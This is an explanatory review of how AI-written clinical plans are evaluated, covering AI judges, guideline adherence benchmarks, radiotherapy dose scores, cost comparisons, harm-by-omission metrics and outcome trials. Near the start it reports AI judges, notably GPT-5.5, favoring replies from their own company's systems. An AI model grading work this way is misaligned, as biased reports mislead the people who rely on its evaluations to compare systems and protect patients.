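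There is less evidence on how style affects AI judges. Buckley and colleagues trained a judge called PrecepTron on physicians' scores and worried that it might learn to give high marks to anything that sounded like AI. For one task, they retrained it on human answers only, compared its scores with the original's, and found no sign of this. None of these studies tested a judge on the same plan in two styles. The same was true of the studies of clinicians, though the experiment would be much cheaper with AI judges.

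Studies conflict on whether AI judges favor their own answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own when it compared pairs without a rubric, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the original studies' rubrics and found no systematic preference for the models' own answers. In the diabetes study, Gemma-4 scored its own plans 0.9 points above the others' without a rubric and 4.4 points below them with one. A rubric might reduce self-preference, but these studies also used different models and tasks.

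An AI judge may score its own answers higher than others' because they are better, so a simple comparison of the scores can't establish bias. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tried to separate bias from quality. He deleted half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations, had four AI systems reply, and asked judges from the same four companies whether each reply dealt appropriately with the missing information. He then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how well each system did overall.

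Judges still favored their own company's system. GPT-5.5 approved its own replies about 10 percentage points more often than expected, enough to change which system looked safest. The p-value was 0.04, about the lowest the test could give (1/24), because there are only 24 ways to match four judges with four systems. This is suggestive evidence from a small study.

Afrasyab also concludes that AI judges are more permissive than clinicians. The four judges approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. But the other clinician approved 70%, which is within the judges' range, so these results don't clearly show that the judges were more lenient than clinicians in general.

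The reversal in dermatology cannot be explained simply by a judge favoring its own company's models, because Gemini is a Google model and both models that wrote plans were OpenAI's. An AI judge could still prefer features that most language models share, whichever company made them, and adding more AI judges would not average out that preference.

### What agreement with experts can prove

Researchers often treat agreement with experts as proof that an AI judge is valid, but it proves this only if the experts' own scores are valid. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', and s the correlation between the experts' scores and the true quality of the plans. The judge's correlation with true quality must then lie between

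rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Here r is the judge's correlation with the experts' ratings, and s is the correlation of those ratings with quality. If the experts are perfect, s is 1 and the judge's correlation with quality is r. If s is 0.6, a judge that matches the experts very well, with r = 0.9, could have a correlation with quality anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. If the judge's departures from the experts are unrelated to quality, its correlation with quality is 0.54, slightly lower than the experts' 0.6.

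The same formula limits what we can conclude from disagreement. If r is 0, as it nearly was among the ten dermatologists, and s is 0.6, the judge's correlation with quality could be anything from −0.8 to 0.8. Nobody has measured s for dermatology plans, so the study doesn't show whether Gemini was a better judge than the panel or a much worse one.

PrecepTron, an AI judge trained on experts, reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, including Goh and colleagues' result that GPT-4 did at least as well on management cases as physicians with their usual references. But Buckley and colleagues point out that the judge inherits the original physicians' preferences and biases, so its results are not independent evidence of whether GPT-4's plans were good.

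Buckley and colleagues also used the judge, PrecepTron, to test the rubric itself. They gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each management case and had PrecepTron score its answers. On four of five questions, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points after seeing 50 tokens, or about 40 words. On three of them, ten tokens were enough. The questions often contained important details about the patient, which may explain part of this. But if a model can score this well without reading most of the case, the rubric probably does little to test whether a plan suits the individual patient. A judge that applies the rubric exactly as physicians do would have the same weakness.

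Evaluators can test an AI judge without relying on expert opinion by deliberately making an answer worse and checking whether its score falls. Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced users' health data with plausible but false values, such as the wrong blood pressure, and had the assistant answer again. For advice and action plans, RubricsTree gave the new answer a lower score every time, while the earlier method did so only 52% of the time. When data was missing instead of false, RubricsTree lowered the score 75% of the time, and the earlier method scored the new answers higher than the originals on average. Evaluators could similarly test a judge of clinical plans by inserting a tenfold overdose or removing a necessary blood test. This would show whether the judge detects the kinds of error they thought to insert, but not how well it ranks two plans without obvious mistakes.

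## Measuring plans against guidelines, dose, cost and harm

To test a plan itself, rather than test its judge by planting errors, evaluators need a reference standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. Researchers have mainly used published guidelines, radiation dose, cost and potential harm. These standards measure different things, so a plan can do well on one and badly on another.

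### Turning a reference work into a test

Bergamaschi and colleagues check plans against *BMJ Best Practice*. They first use a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to list the tests, competing diagnoses and complications covered in each article and to turn the treatment advice into a decision tree. Each branch describes a kind of patient and gives the first-line and second-line treatments, acceptable alternatives, doses and warnings. Further branches cover what to do if a treatment fails. In the tree for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the rhythm, while a stable outpatient needs drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots.

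The model then writes patient cases that fit a single path through the tree or a single item from the lists. Automated checks send a case back if the patient's details don't lead clearly to one branch or if they give away the answer. No specialist reviewed the cases individually. The 354 American editions among the 436 articles yielded 32,621 usable cases, from which the researchers sampled 3,200, split evenly among diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. They used the other 82 articles, which are international editions, for regional comparisons.

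The AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assigns each plan one of four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4, adherent | Matches the recommendation or a suitable alternative | An equivalent drug from the same class |
| 3, minor deviation | Not ideal, but safe | No routine monitoring |
| 2, moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | No first-line treatment |
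| 1, major deviation | Dangerous | An unsafe dose, or a missed sign of a life-threatening illness |

Adherence is the percentage of plans at level 4. The best result without the guideline in the prompt was 84.6%, from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it could search the web and merge four drafts into one plan. The same model reached 83.1% from the case alone and 96.2% with the relevant extract from *BMJ Best Practice* in its prompt, so most of the shortfall probably came from not knowing what the reference work recommends. Major deviations stayed below 1% in every setup. The researchers tested only the Flash and Flash Lite versions of Google's Gemini, so the results don't show how other companies' models would perform.

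Some of the remaining errors may come from the evaluation rather than the model. In one case about investigating Crohn's disease, the judge expected antibiotics, which appear only in the article's treatment section, but the researchers had given the model only the section on tests.

### A grader that agreed 89% of the time

The judge chose the same level as a physician on 178 of 200 AI plans, or 89%. This figure overstates the agreement because the physicians rated 158 of the plans adherent, so a grader that always answered "adherent" would have matched them on 79%. The published cross-tabulation implies a kappa of about 0.67, which is still reasonable agreement.

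The judge was less accurate on the plans that mattered most, those the physicians faulted. It passed 13 of these 42 plans as adherent. It also marked down eight plans that the physicians considered adherent. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's overall adherence figure (81.5%) was close to the physicians' (79%). The judge is therefore better suited to estimating a system's average adherence than to identifying individual bad plans. The physicians rated only one of the 200 plans a major deviation, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether the judge recognizes dangerous plans.

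The design probably raised the agreement as well. Before rating a plan, each physician saw the level an earlier version of the judge had given it, then confirmed or corrected that level. A physician who was unsure may have just confirmed it. The researchers then adjusted the judge's instructions to fit the physicians' ratings and measured agreement on the same 200 plans. A judge tuned to one set of answers will usually do worse on a new set. Only one physician rated each plan, so we don't know how often two physicians would have agreed. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for blinded validation that includes plans by physicians and more plans with severe errors.

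They also tested whether an AI judge grades the same plan differently when its style changes, which the other studies of AI judges did not do. They rewrote the 200 plans in clipped phrases and again in wordy prose 2.6 times as long, keeping the clinical actions the same. The judge gave 97% of the clipped plans and 96% of the wordy ones the same level as the originals, compared with 98.5% when it graded the original text a second time. Padding therefore hardly affects this judge's grades, but extra content can still raise a plan's level because the judge marks plans down for omissions.

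### Physicians with and without AI advice

Nine primary care physicians divided the 200 cases among themselves. For each case, they wrote a plan using any references except AI, then saw an AI plan and could revise their own. The judge rated 50.5% of their first plans adherent, compared with 70.0% of the revised plans and 81.5% of the AI plans for the same cases.

Only 2% of the physicians' plans were major deviations, so the 50.5% does not mean that half of them were dangerous. The physicians lost marks mostly for omissions, and more than half of the cases belonged in a hospital or with a specialist. After the physicians saw the AI's advice, their adherence rose from about 61% to 74% on ordinary primary care cases and from 30% to 60% on specialist cases.

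Bergamaschi and colleagues add that doctors write short notes, spread tests over several visits and limit referrals that are unlikely to help. A language model can list every test in the textbook with no extra effort. The judge had also never been calibrated on physicians' plans, so we don't know if it scores their shorthand as highly as a colleague would. Since no group of physicians revised their plans without AI, some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

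### Good reasons to depart from a guideline

Three articles apply to an 85-year-old with heart failure, diabetes and arthritis, and following all of them could mean more drugs than the patient can safely take. The judge accepts suitable alternatives, but its instructions require it to follow the reference on how severe the illness is, where to treat the patient and which thresholds apply, even if a doctor has a good reason to disagree.

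Such conflicts probably arise less often in the benchmark than in a clinic, because the automated checks filter out patients whose details support more than one course of action. The checks also filter out cases where the hard part is deciding whether to follow the guideline at all. High adherence on the remaining cases is therefore good evidence that a system can apply a recommendation to patients who fit it, but weak evidence of how the system would handle other patients.

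Many departures from guidelines are mistakes. One case described a patient with back pain, foot weakness and a reduced ankle reflex, for whom the guideline calls for an immediate MRI. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had the full article in its prompt, it usually delayed the scan because it applied a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain. An adherence score detects this kind of error consistently and with little effort.

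The seven models' adherence averaged 11.1 percentage points lower on the international version than on the American version across the 731 pairs of cases that contrast the two editions. Giving the models the correct international article raised adherence on those cases by 18.9 points, while giving them the wrong region's article lowered it. One would want to know which differences between the editions affect patients and which are matters of custom before concluding that a model is worse at treating patients outside the United States.

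Guidelines also change, so the same plan can go from adherent to deviating. The researchers wrote 630 cases about recommendations that had changed between December 2025 and September 2026, and the models averaged 70.9%, often losing marks because they gave the older advice. The lower mark is deserved if new evidence prompted the revision, but it means much less if the editors only changed their minds about a close call.

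### Scoring a radiotherapy plan by dose

Much of a radiotherapy plan's quality depends on how much radiation each part of the body would receive. The doctor prescribes a dose for the tumor in gray (Gy), a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. A human planner or an AI system then chooses the machine settings, and software calculates the dose that every small block of tissue would receive. The plan should give the tumor the prescribed dose and keep the dose to nearby organs below set limits.

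*Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists dose goals for treating a cancer behind the nose. The main tumor should receive 69.96 Gy over 33 sessions. No part of the spinal cord should receive more than 45 Gy, and no more than 5% of the brainstem should receive 60 Gy or more. A plan that would give at least 60 Gy to 1.2 cubic centimeters of a 30-cubic-centimeter brainstem meets the brainstem goal, because that is 4% of its volume.

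Such figures make it easy to compare two plans for the same patient. In *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, automated plans for ten patients with head and neck cancer met the target for tumor coverage. Compared with the manual plans, they lowered the maximum dose to the brainstem by an average of 5.1 Gy and to the spinal cord by 2.9 Gy.

A language model can report these figures without evaluating them. *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans* (2025) describes a system in which separate tools compare a plan's doses with those in earlier plans and check them against limits, while the language model retrieves and summarizes the results. The model's summaries matched the tools' figures in every case tested. A high percentile means only that the plan compares well with earlier plans,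 which may have been poor.

Dose figures also leave things out. The usual summary is a dose-volume histogram, a curve showing how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues point out in *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) that two plans can have identical curves but hot spots in different places. A single figure can also improve because the plan is worse in another way. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), a planner based on GPT-4.1 mini produced a slightly lower maximum dose than a stronger version and matched the high-dose region more closely to the tumor, but it did so by protecting nearby organs inadequately.

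Developers often use a different dose score, which measures how closely an AI system's predicted dose matches the dose in a human-made plan. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of AI models in which this accuracy had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.62 with the quality of the finished plans. This may be partly because a patient can have several good plans. An AI system loses accuracy if its plan differs from the human's, even if it is just as good or better.

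Experts also choose the goals and decide which take priority when a plan cannot meet them all. Wang and colleagues based their goals on experience at their own institution and gave the brainstem and spinal cord priority over less critical organs. Another hospital might accept a little more dose to a salivary gland in return for better coverage of the tumor. The two hospitals could therefore prefer different plans, even though the software would calculate the same doses for both.

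### Dose and the oncologist's choice

A 2021 study by McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto compared AI and human radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer. The AI system had learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients. According to Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, oncologists chose between an AI plan and a human one without knowing which was which. They chose first for 50 patients who had already been treated, and then for 50 new patients who would receive the chosen plan.

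| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI plans rated acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| AI plan chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% |
| AI plan chosen when it was the superior plan | 92% | 71% |

The acceptability figures come from AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, and the figures in the last row come from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a report of a talk by one of the researchers. The AI plan was superior in about 80% of cases in both phases. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the superior plans as quantitatively better and confirmed by consensus review. The quality of the AI's plans seems to have stayed the same while the oncologists became less willing to choose them.

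Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, told Borfitz that when the two plans were of comparable quality, the oncologists seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. That can't be the whole explanation, because their preference for AI plans fell about as much when the AI plan was superior (21 points) as it did overall (22 points). The phases also involved different patients and partly different oncologists, seven in the first and nine in the second. An oncologist treating a real patient may also have known something that wasn't in the dose figures. UroToday reports that the oncologists tended to believe a human had made the plan they picked, much as the Swedish clinicians attributed the replies they liked to human experts.

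None of these reports describes patient outcomes, so we can't tell whether the oncologists were wrong to pass over the superior plans. But the study is a good reason to doubt that preferences in a simulation, even a blinded one, predict what doctors choose when they are responsible for the result.

Later studies found that oncologists also differ from one another. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared automated and manual plans for 16 cases. They agreed on 11 of them. For the eight tumors away from the center of the chest, one oncologist preferred the automated plan in 62.5% of cases and the other in 37.5%. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, two oncologists almost never preferred the AI plan, while two others often did. The dose to each organ didn't depend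 on who reviewed the plan, so the disagreement must come from how they weighed each organ, from features the dose summaries don't capture, or from habit.

Oncologists agree more readily on whether a plan is acceptable than on which plan is better. Both lung oncologists considered every automated plan usable. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three reviewers each assessed plans for 20 patients. They approved the automated plan in 58 of 60 reviews and the manual plan in 55, but were more divided on which was better, preferring the automated plan in 45 of 60 comparisons. Senior clinicians who reviewed 15 AI plans blind for Boyer-Chammard and colleagues considered 14 acceptable without changes.

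When nearly every plan passes, acceptability ratings are little help in choosing the best one, and the dose figures become more useful. Wang and colleagues report that clinicians accepted 95% of AI plans for 242 patients after a single round of optimization, and that all the plans met the tumor coverage targets. In their workflow, scanning, planning and treatment happen in one session, typically within 30 minutes. Clinicians who accepted a plan in that setting judged it good enough to use, but would not necessarily have chosen it over a carefully made manual plan.

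### What the plan would cost

Clinicians who score a plan may not consider its cost. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study of cost by Aran, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues. They gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and asked for plans. They then priced every test and referral in the AI systems' and treating physicians' plans at 2026 Medicare rates.

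The AI plans averaged $314 per visit, about 3.2 times the $97 average for the physicians' plans. Extra tests and extra referrals each accounted for roughly half of the difference. Physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, but every AI system recommended some in those visits, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine did not recommend less than general chatbots. Telling the systems to consider cost narrowed the gap but did not close it.

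The comparison may understate the difference in total spending because the published prices cover only tests and referrals, and the AI systems recommended nearly twice as many new medications. Extra tests also lead to further costs when they produce false positives. If a healthy patient has ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

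The cost study is strong evidence that AI plans use more resources, but it doesn't show whether those resources are wasted. A cheaper plan is not necessarily better, since doing nothing costs the least. The study did not determine how many of the extra tests would have found something useful, and the physicians may have ordered too few. They had also seen the patient, which can make a test unnecessary for reasons the notes don't record. An AI system that writes one plan from a summary may reasonably list tests that a doctor would leave until the next visit.

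### Harm from what a plan leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to measure the harm a plan could do if someone followed it exactly and did nothing else. They selected 100 cases across ten specialties from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice.

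Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated every one from 1 to 9, and the rating determines what happens to a plan's score:

| Rating | What the plan should do | If it does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Include the action | Severe harm by omission |
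| 8 | Include the action | Moderate harm by omission |
| 7 | Include the action | Mild harm by omission |
| 4–6 | Either | No harm recorded |
| 3 | Leave the action out | Mild harm by commission |
| 2 | Leave the action out | Moderate harm by commission |
| 1 | Leave the action out | Severe harm by commission |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The main score gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, and precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, counting only recommendations on the list. The score combines the two:

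F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has one appropriate action with a weight of 24, one with a weight of 8 and two with a weight of 1, for a total of 34. A plan that includes everything except the most important action has a recall of 10/34, or 29%. A plan that includes only that action has a recall of 24/34, or 71%. A checklist that counted every action equally would score the first plan higher, with three items out of four compared with one out of four.

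Tests from mid-2026 covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A blank plan would have carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, about one and a half times the worst system's rate.

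Raters can miss harm from omissions because people often think of harm as something a plan adds, such as a wrong drug. A short, cautious plan can look safe to a rater who checks only what it contains. *IatroBench* (2026) also scores harm by omission, from 0 to 4, and its results suggest that omissions can be concentrated in particular subjects. In two scenarios about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and 2.4 for omission harm, while Anthropic's Opus model scored 0 in both.

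The percentages in *First, do NOHARM* are not rates of injury, because no patient received any of the plans. A doctor reading one would probably supply some of the missing steps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their AI grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. The grader agreed with physicians on which actions a plan contained (kappa of 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

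The harm ratings are expert opinion. The physicians' ratings fell within two points of one another for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but this excludes uncertain actions, on which more disagreement would be expected. Many of the physicians worked at academic hospitals and may share habits. The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are not based on patients' experience or on evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose them because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the systems.

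The list of actions also has a weakness because it came from language models. A doctor's plan gets no credit for a valuable step that none of the eight models proposed, and an unusual but dangerous recommendation might go unpenalized. However, the physicians rated the actions before seeing any of the plans, so a plan's style or author could not sway their ratings.

Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each, with and without access to AI. Physicians scored higher with access, but still lower than many AI systems alone, partly because they left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. The scoring counts every such omission as an error, though some may have been deliberate, if a physician thought a mild benefit was not worth another appointment or blood test.

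### One plan, several scores

In this example, which uses invented ratings and prices, a woman has a simple bladder infection. Experts give the right antibiotic a weight of 8, and a urine test and advice on when to return a weight of 1 each. The short plan includes only the antibiotic and the advice. The long plan adds the urine test, a blood panel, a kidney ultrasound and a referral to a urologist. Experts consider the last three uncertain, and Wu and colleagues give an uncertain action a third of the weight of a mild one.

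| | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline level | 3, minor deviation | 4, adherent |
| Recall | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 91% |
| Harm-weighted F1 | 95% | 95% |
| Cost of tests and referrals | $0 | $280 |

The long plan does better on the guideline, the short plan does better on cost, and their harm scores are nearly the same. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to ignore financial harm, so the long plan's three doubtful items have little effect on its harm score. Training a system on the guideline level alone would teach it to write the long plan, a small example of Goodhart's law.

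Listing every plausible step in a plan raises adherence and reduces omissions, but it also raises cost. The physicians whose plans Bergamaschi and colleagues scored lost marks for omitting tests and treatments, while those in the cost study spent less than a third as much as the AI systems. MYCIN's developers met a similar problem when the county hospital's doctors prescribed extra drugs to cover every pathogen. Tools built for medicine did best on potential harm, but medical systems in the cost study were no more restrained in their spending than general chatbots. The two studies may not have tested the same products.

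Dose can conflict with the other standards in a different way. A radiotherapy plan may meet every dose goal for the tumor and the surrounding organs but require 33 sessions at a hospital the patient can't reach. Its dose score would still be perfect, because the score is calculated on the assumption that radiotherapy is the right treatment and that the patient will attend.

Evaluators could learn more by applying several standards to the same plans. Asking AI systems to consider cost made their plans cheaper, and asking for completeness improved the general-purpose models' scores in Wu and colleagues' tests. Neither study shows whether the cheaper plans left out anything important. If researchers scored the cost-conscious plans on the harm benchmark, they could see whether the savings came from dropping standard panels or tests that patients needed.

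Combining the results into one number would require putting a price on harm. In the cost study, the AI plans cost $217 more per visit than the physicians' plans. If the extra care prevented one severe omission in every 50 visits, preventing each omission would cost about $10,900. If it prevented one in every 1,000, each would cost $217,000. Whether either amount is worth paying depends on how many of those omissions would have injured a patient, which none of these benchmarks measures.

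## Expert ratings and what happens to patients

Researchers have to follow patients to learn whether higher-rated plans help them. Some of the best evidence comes from two studies of AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite the studies together because their results seem to diverge. The first found fewer errors. The second, a randomized trial of essentially the same system, found better plans but no statistically significant fall in treatment failure.

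### Two studies of AI Consult

Patients at Penda usually see clinical officers, who have less training than physicians. As an officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks the notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the written records of 5,666 visits from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

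*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which began four days after the first study ended. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

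| | First study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | January 30 to April 18 | April 22 to July 16 |
| Clinics and clinicians | 15 and 106 | 16 and 103 |
| Patients | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,347 patients |
| Rated diagnoses (95% CI) | 16% fewer errors (7% to 24%) | 1.74 times the odds of a better rating (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Rated treatment (95% CI) | 13% fewer errors (7% to 18%) | 1.71 times the odds of a better rating (1.25 to 2.34) |
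| Patients, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days (p = 0.23) | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure (p = 0.13 after adjustment) |

In the trial, failures were slightly more common with the tool, but the odds ratio adjusted for differences between clinics and officers was 0.77 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the patients in the tool group, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimate favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics.

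Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. This result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none, so it does not establish that better plans make no difference.

### Why better plans may not have changed outcomes

Low statistical power is enough to explain the lack of a significant result. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would drop only from 2% to 1.74%. Researchers would need roughly 130,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, based on the standard formula and the trial's allowance for clustering. A 13% reduction also lies well inside the trial's confidence interval, so the two studies' results are compatible.

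One likely reason the benefit might be so small is that many of the patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The first study's published figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better. Even if all the patients who were not feeling better had received faulty plans, more than nine in ten patients with faulty plans would have felt better within eight days. This is a rough calculation, because only about 39% of patients answered. An unnecessary antibiotic can also do harm that a patient never notices, by encouraging resistant bacteria.

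Another possibility is that patients did not carry out the plans. They may not have bought the drug or gone to the specialist, and the trial's outcomes included neither. Officers also ignored some of the tool's advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. This would limit how much the tool could improve the plans, but it cannot explain a gap between plans and outcomes, because the raters scored the plans that the officers finally wrote.

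Earlier exposure to AI Consult could have had a similar effect, because some officers in the trial's control group had probably used it during the first study and may have kept what they learned. In that study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool.

The raters may have rewarded things that do not affect recovery, which would be the most troubling explanation for anyone who relies on expert ratings. They saw only the record, so an officer could earn a higher score just by writing down advice they would have given anyway. By the end of the first study, notes written with the tool had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. In the trial, the decisions that the researchers checked changed little. The odds ratio was 0.86 for correct antibiotic use (95% CI 0.48 to 1.55) and 0.85 for a new diagnosis of high blood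 pressure (0.67 to 1.08). These intervals are wide, though, and spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient.

Korom and colleagues found an apparent reduction in treatment errors of 13% when physicians rated the records and 22% when GPT-4.1 rated them. They suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, since a language model had already checked the notes as the officers wrote them. The physicians' ratings were noisy, and two physicians agreed on whether a visit contained a treatment error only a little more often than chance (kappa of 0.22). Such random noise would tend to hide a real improvement rather than create a false one.

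### Reviewers who had examined the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who only read the record reach different conclusions from doctors who met the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients. They wrote a plan for each, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Academic physicians reviewed the records of 59 of these patients without meeting them.

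For those 59 patients, the academic physicians were 16 percentage points less likely to find an error in the revised plan than in the original. The on-site physicians were 4 points less likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the larger group they reviewed, the on-site physicians found errors in about 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was less than one point lower. They saw small improvements, such as a 2.5-point drop in the share of plans that left out a needed drug. But tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

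The model's feedback led the health workers to add 27 laboratory tests for anemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each came back positive. The feedback did not significantly improve how well the plans matched treatment to the patients who needed it, but the health workers said that it improved care in 95% of visits.

This is fairly good evidence that academic physicians can judge a plan to be better when a doctor who knows the patient sees little improvement, but it does not prove that the academic physicians were wrong. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the drugs. The researchers chose the 59 patients because their on-site ratings were unusually bad or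 had changed sharply, so these patients were not typical.

Imperfect blinding probably does not explain the result. The on-site physicians correctly guessed which plan had AI help somewhat more often than chance, but they tended to prefer the plans they believed were AI-assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the estimates.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may be true at once. Each predicts something that researchers could check:

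| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few patients | A much larger trial, or several trials combined, finds a similar benefit with a narrower interval |
| Illnesses that resolve anyway | Patients who need treatment benefit, for example through lower blood pressure after six months, but patients with colds do not |
| Plans not carried out | Pharmacy and referral records show many missed steps, and randomly assigned help with those steps increases the benefit |
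| Ratings that reward the wrong things | Among equally sick patients, those with higher-rated plans do no better |

The last test may be difficult even with the ratings of 2,000 visits that Agweyu and colleagues plan to release together with the patients' outcomes. At a failure rate of 2%, those visits would include only about 40 failures. Severity would also complicate the comparison, since sicker patients may receive more careful plans and still have more failures. Researchers would learn more by rating every plan for a condition in which bad outcomes are common.

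### Urgent care and unblinded reviewers

Reviewers have also compared AI recommendations with what doctors did for real patients, but did not follow up on the patients. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic. An AI system from K Health questions each patient by chat and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video.

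Reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal (95% CI 72.7% to 80.9%), compared with 67.1% of the physicians' decisions (62.9% to 71.1%). They scored the two equally in 68% of visits, the AI higher in 21% and the physician higher in 11%. The AI did especially well on urinary symptoms, where physicians sometimes skipped urine tests. The physicians were better at adapting when the patient's story changed during the call.

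Dinerstein (2025), in *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, points out that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI and that K Health, which paid for the study, helped review them. He also objects that the study had no data on outcomes and left out visits in which the AI's confidence was low. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticizes the publicity, including promotion by an investor in K Health.

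Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledged that knowing the source may have biased the reviewers, and explained that the AI's recommendations and the physicians' notes had different formats. They also stated that researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai had interpreted the results independently of K Health. This only partly addresses the problem, because Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic and independent interpretation cannot remove a bias already in the scores. The AI's lead came from a net 9.5% of visits, so a slight bias among the reviewers could account for much of it.

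The objection about confidence is weaker. The AI withheld its recommendations in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, or 21%. Leaving those visits out is reasonable when judging the advice the system gives, but it would be misleading when comparing AI and physicians across all patients.

The average kappa of 0.76 may also overstate how well the reviewers agreed, because it was calculated from final scores. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two reviewers disagreed enough that a third joined them to discuss the case before all three gave final scores.

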